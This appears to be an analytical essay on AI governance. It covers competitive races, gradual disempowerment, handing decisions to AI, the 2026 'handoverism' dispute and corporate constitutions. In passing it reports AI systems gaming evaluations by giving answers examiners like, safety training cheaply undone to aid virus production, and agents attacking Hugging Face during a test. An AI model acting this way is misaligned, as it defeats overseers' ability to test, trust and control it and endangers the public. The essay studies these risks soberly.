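In the 1990s a Japanese doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo, tried to bring about the end of the world. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) cites a historian's account that police found the cult had enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Yet its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI could give such groups the competence they usually lack.

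If the danger comes from selfish or malicious aims, better knowledge can make it worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better knowledge cuts the harm a well-meaning institution does from 50 units to 10, but raises the harm a malicious one does from 100 to 300. If a share *m* of institutions is malicious and the rest are well-meaning, knowledge reduces the total harm only if 40(1 − *m*) > 200*m*, which means *m* must be below one in six. Selfishness without malice can have the same effect. A company that learns which students most want to quit its app could use that information to keep them instead of helping them leave.

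But bad aims do not explain why China's leaders killed the birds that protected their harvests, because even a ruler who cared only about staying in power would have wanted good harvests.

On this view, power should go to people with good aims, and many AI developers believe they are such people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises one such plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The plan comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open the option of having the more responsible AI companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin compares this with an openly domineering proposal by an American entrepreneur and argues that the two plans amount to the same thing, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys".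 Even if that belief were true, the winners would still need to know what to do with their lead.

### Competition that nobody steers

A company can understand a danger and still go ahead because it expects its rivals to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition in July asking the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

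Understanding the hazard may not help. Suppose two companies each gain 8 if both slow down and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 3 instead of 8. They already know this, so explaining it to them would change nothing.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, an organisation that keeps its human staff will fall behind, so most will replace them. People then have less money and less bargaining power, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason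 to listen to voters. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because people with less economic power also have less influence over the government. Rulers would no longer need the "many hands" they have relied on, and this would not require a coup or an AI rebellion.

*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks organisations concerned with AI have already ended up helping to bring about advanced AI faster, whatever their original goals.

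Competition is a poor explanation of some earlier disasters, however. No rival forced Mao to kill sparrows, and Australia's benefits agency had no competitor. Competition can also protect people, since patients with a choice of hospitals can leave a bad one. The most serious version of the argument also depends on a forecast that AI will replace most human work.

If competition is the danger, someone has to be able to impose limits on all the competitors at once. That would probably be a government, or a body that several governments create, and it would need a great deal of power. It would also have to know what limits to set. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have over institutions and acting to protect that influence, which would at least give such a body a goal.

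### Power itself

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that the debate about AI pays too much attention to whether machines will escape human control. He points out that an entirely obedient system could still do great damage if it worked for Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks the most important issue is how much power the system gives to whoever controls it, or to itself if nobody does.

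He reasons that helpful and harmful knowledge are often the same knowledge. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and computer chips, but also nuclear weapons. He is especially worried that science will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. AI that speeds up science would find such a recipe sooner, if one exists.

This challenges premise 5, which treats power and understanding as separate, with understanding falling behind. In Nielsen's view, understanding the physical world is itself a source of power, and governance falls behind. If so, faster progress in physics or biology would widen the gap between power and governance.

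Nielsen also thinks that many researchers who try to make AI safe are adding to the danger. One of their techniques, training a model on people's judgements of its answers, made ChatGPT much more polite. This helped make ChatGPT hugely popular and start a race to build more powerful systems. Others can also undo such training. He cites an experiment in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

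Nielsen offers a good objection to his own argument. People in 5000 BCE would probably have expected universal destruction if they had been told that each person would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. Instead, societies developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He also notes that the US military has never staged a coup despite its power. Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen thinks it likely, while an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely.

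Nielsen wants people to build governance and defences outside the AI companies instead of making those companies more central. This does not mean giving everyone dangerous tools. Suppose each group that can make a deadly virus has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in any year. With 10 such groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% a year, but with 10,000 groups it is more than 99.9%. Some kinds of power are too dangerous for anyone to have, whether one group or many. Nielsen admits he has no complete plan. Defensive work may also strengthen the AI companies, because it increasingly relies on AI.

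### Ignorance as a reason to spread power

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. A shipper knows which boat is half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. Prices let such people coordinate without sharing everything they know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. A planner's ignorance is therefore a reason to leave decisions to people who know the circumstances.

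Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), but he focused more on how governments learn. A government that changes school hours, exams and teachers' pay in the same year can't tell which change made results worse. If it changes one thing at a time, it can find the mistake and reverse it. Popper also thought that plans to remake a whole society need strong rulers, who tend to silence the complaints that would reveal their errors. James C. Scott later found this pattern in the state schemes he studied. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, also thought safety lay in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

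Some writers apply this reasoning to AI. Pierre Lemieux argued on Econlib in 2023 that a state in control of AI might use it against disobedient individuals, so the risk would be lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments shared control. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who has a commercial interest in this conclusion, made a similar case in July 2026. He presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments.

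A planner using AI could certainly gather more of the knowledge Hayek described than an office could in 1945. But the planner could not gather all of it in advance, because people form some of their preferences only when they face a choice.

The main objection to spreading power is that some problems need large, coordinated action. If a few countries had refused to join the campaign against smallpox, travellers could have kept carrying the virus to the others. The price of a spray can did not include the damage its gas would do to the ozone layer, so it gave buyers no reason to use less. Acting only after harm appears can also be too late. Dean Ball, who works on long-term policy at OpenAI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Reacting is reasonable when a government can repair the harm, but not when the harm is a pandemic that kills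 most people.

Popper could accept much of this. He judged reforms less by their size than by whether reformers were cautious and ready for surprises. The Montreal Protocol covered the whole world but required regular reviews, so it largely met his standard. His and Hayek's arguments support leaving most power with people who have the relevant knowledge. A central body would get only the tasks that smaller bodies cannot do, on terms that others could change.

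### Ignorance as a reason to let AI decide

Ignorance can also support the opposite conclusion. If people do not know what they want or what their actions will cause, perhaps they should let a wiser AI decide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. A powerful AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that understood why he asked would give him box B. "Extrapolated" refers to this step from what he asks for to what he would ask for if he knew more. "Coherent" means that the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone's wishes so that the programmers would not impose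 their own values and nobody would have a reason to fight over control of the AI.

The proposal addresses premises 1 and 2 together. It would have helped the families who voted to leave their valley, because the AI could have foreseen that they would regret leaving. But it assumes that a person who knew more would reach one definite answer. That assumption is false if her conclusions would depend on which facts she learned first, or if nobody can rank her options. Different people's extrapolated wishes may also agree on very little.

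Someone must also choose the AI and check that it is wise, which requires some of the knowledge that people lack. Scott Alexander has written that he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning its aims were right. Teslo (2026) replies in *Handing over humanity* that it is unclear how anyone could ever determine this.

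Suppose one in ten candidate systems deserves such trust, and a test passes 95% of those. Suppose it also passes 30% of the others, because a system can learn to give the answers its examiners like. Then only 26% of the systems that pass deserve trust. To improve the test, the examiners would need to know which of the answers they liked were wrong.

People can choose advisers who know more than they do. A patient who can't operate can still pick a good surgeon by checking how many earlier patients recovered, and regulators can judge self-driving cars by counting crashes. These methods work because people can recognise a recovery or a crash. There is no similar record for an AI that decides what people should want. People therefore have a better reason to hand decisions to AI when they lack knowledge of the world than when they don't know what they want.

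Although the AI would formally hold power on everyone's behalf, the people who wrote its instructions and declared it trustworthy would have held great power before it did.

### The dispute of November 2026

Leading AI companies disagreed in November 2026 over handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared the idea to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

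Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

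Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while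 building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Castro reported that Amodei did point to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his public statements and thought the Axios article uncharitable. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover.

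The remarks that Mills quoted are good evidence that Amodei wants AI to take over some important tasks, but weaker evidence that he wants it to govern. Enough tasks can add up to government, though. Deciding one family's benefits is a task, but if AI decides every family's benefits and no official has time to read the files, the AI in effect governs that part of their lives. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

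Amodei's reply includes an answer to those who would defer to AI whenever it makes better decisions. If self-determination matters more than efficiency, people can have a right to run their own affairs even when AI would run them better. This defence of human control does not depend on people knowing what is best for them.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October lecture in which Ball said people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. If he is right, competition would drive the handover more than any belief in the wisdom of AI. Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies have no workable alternative. The only less bad plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

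### Whether the argument also condemns regulators

If ignorance makes powerful institutions dangerous, it should make regulators dangerous too. A regulator that can stop every AI company in a country has great power and may understand AI less well than the companies do. In 2017, Australia's Ombudsman, whose job was to catch official mistakes, criticised how the government ran Robodebt but did not report that the scheme was unlawful.

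This objection is partly right, because nothing in the five premises implies that a regulator's judgement is better than a company's. But a regulator can sometimes do good even if it knows little. The earlier dam has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −12, so building it is worth 1.2 on average. If a regulator who is right with probability *a* decides whether to allow it, the average value becomes 6*a* − 4.8(1 − *a*). This is more than 1.2 if *a* is above about 56%, so a regulator only slightly more accurate than a coin toss improves the result.

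If the government could undo a bad dam for a total loss of 2, the regulator would have to be right more than 88% of the time to be worth having. So the argument from ignorance supports a veto over permanent acts much more strongly than it supports a veto over all acts.

A veto can also do permanent harm, for example when a regulator blocks a drug that would have saved lives. Regulators therefore need limits too, such as a right of appeal against their decisions.

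### Rules that companies write for themselves

One argument for having AI companies restrain their own systems is that they know those systems best. Anthropic's constitution for Claude attempts this, and it covers even power grabs by Anthropic. Critics reply that such a document does not bind the company, though it may restrain the model.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, points out that Anthropic writes the constitution, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at will. It compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure to bind his successors. Anthropic's leaders may also change, or its shareholders may want something else.

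The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, adds that voluntary principles tend to last until they become inconvenient. By Abiri's account, OpenAI said for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. Anthropic told *TIME* magazine that it would not necessarily use its constitution to train models for the US military.

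Abiri also objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a system that people use in dozens of countries. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped with the company's by roughly half. A model trained on them showed less bias on nine social measures and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. The experiment shows that the public can participate, though a sample of Americans has no more authority than Anthropic to choose values for people in other countries.

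Companies sometimes keep to their principles despite serious harm to themselves. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Abiri gives Anthropic credit for resisting but notes that the limits came from its contract, not from the constitution. He argues that the decision to let AI help choose bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's moral courage.

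This doubt about written promises is old. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens OpenAI's blog on the future of free societies with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain power.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to its safety tests and internal discussions. The board could delay the release of any system by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. If Anthropic feared falling behind, it could promise to accept such a review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. The board could act without knowing whether a system was safe, as long as it had good reason to look again.

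### What each remedy asks people to know

Since every position leaves somebody ignorant in charge of something, it is useful to compare remedies by how much knowledge they require.

| Remedy | What people have to know | What they need not know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated powers | Whether they have a serious objection | Which policy is best | Every body makes the same mistake, or they block too much |
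| Trial periods and expiry dates | What failure would look like and when it would appear | Whether the policy will work | The harm appears too late, or renewal becomes routine |
| A long reflection before permanent choices | Which choices are permanent, and how to keep the world safe while waiting | What people ultimately want | Whoever enforces the wait becomes too powerful |

Separated powers work best when the bodies judge independently. Suppose three bodies each approve 90% of good proposals and 30% of harmful ones, and a proposal needs all three approvals. Then 73% of good proposals pass, but only 2.7% of harmful ones. If all three follow the advice of the same AI model, 90% of good proposals and 30% of harmful ones pass, just as if there were only one body. Separated powers also restrain rulers who mean harm, so people can adopt them without first agreeing whether malice or ignorance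 is the greater danger.

An expiry date ends a policy unless someone makes a case for keeping it. If Robodebt had needed a new vote after a year, its supporters would have had to defend it while newspapers were reporting false debts. But renewal can become a habit. The US Congress set expiry dates for several of the surveillance powers it created after the September 2001 attacks, then made most of them permanent in 2006.

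Trials and regular checks also have to happen at the right time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, warns that companies may rush tests before release because they are in a hurry to put out new models. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every three months. The attack on Hugging Face supports her point, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

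The long reflection is the most ambitious of these remedies. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time working out what kind of future it wants, before doing anything it cannot undo. This proposal suits premise 1 well because people would not have to know at the start what they want.

But they would have to prevent anyone from making a permanent choice in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that this would take something like a world government, which might never give up its control. People would also need protection from persuasive AI while they reflected, or they might adopt its opinions. And they may not get a calm period in which to begin. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects much AI policy to emerge from a series of overlapping emergencies, such as AI discovering serious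 flaws in the software that runs the internet.

A less demanding version would postpone only a few choices that people already recognise as permanent, such as who will own other star systems, and let ordinary life go on. This would not prevent the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which thousands of managers each decide to replace a few more clerks and nobody ever faces a single permanent choice.
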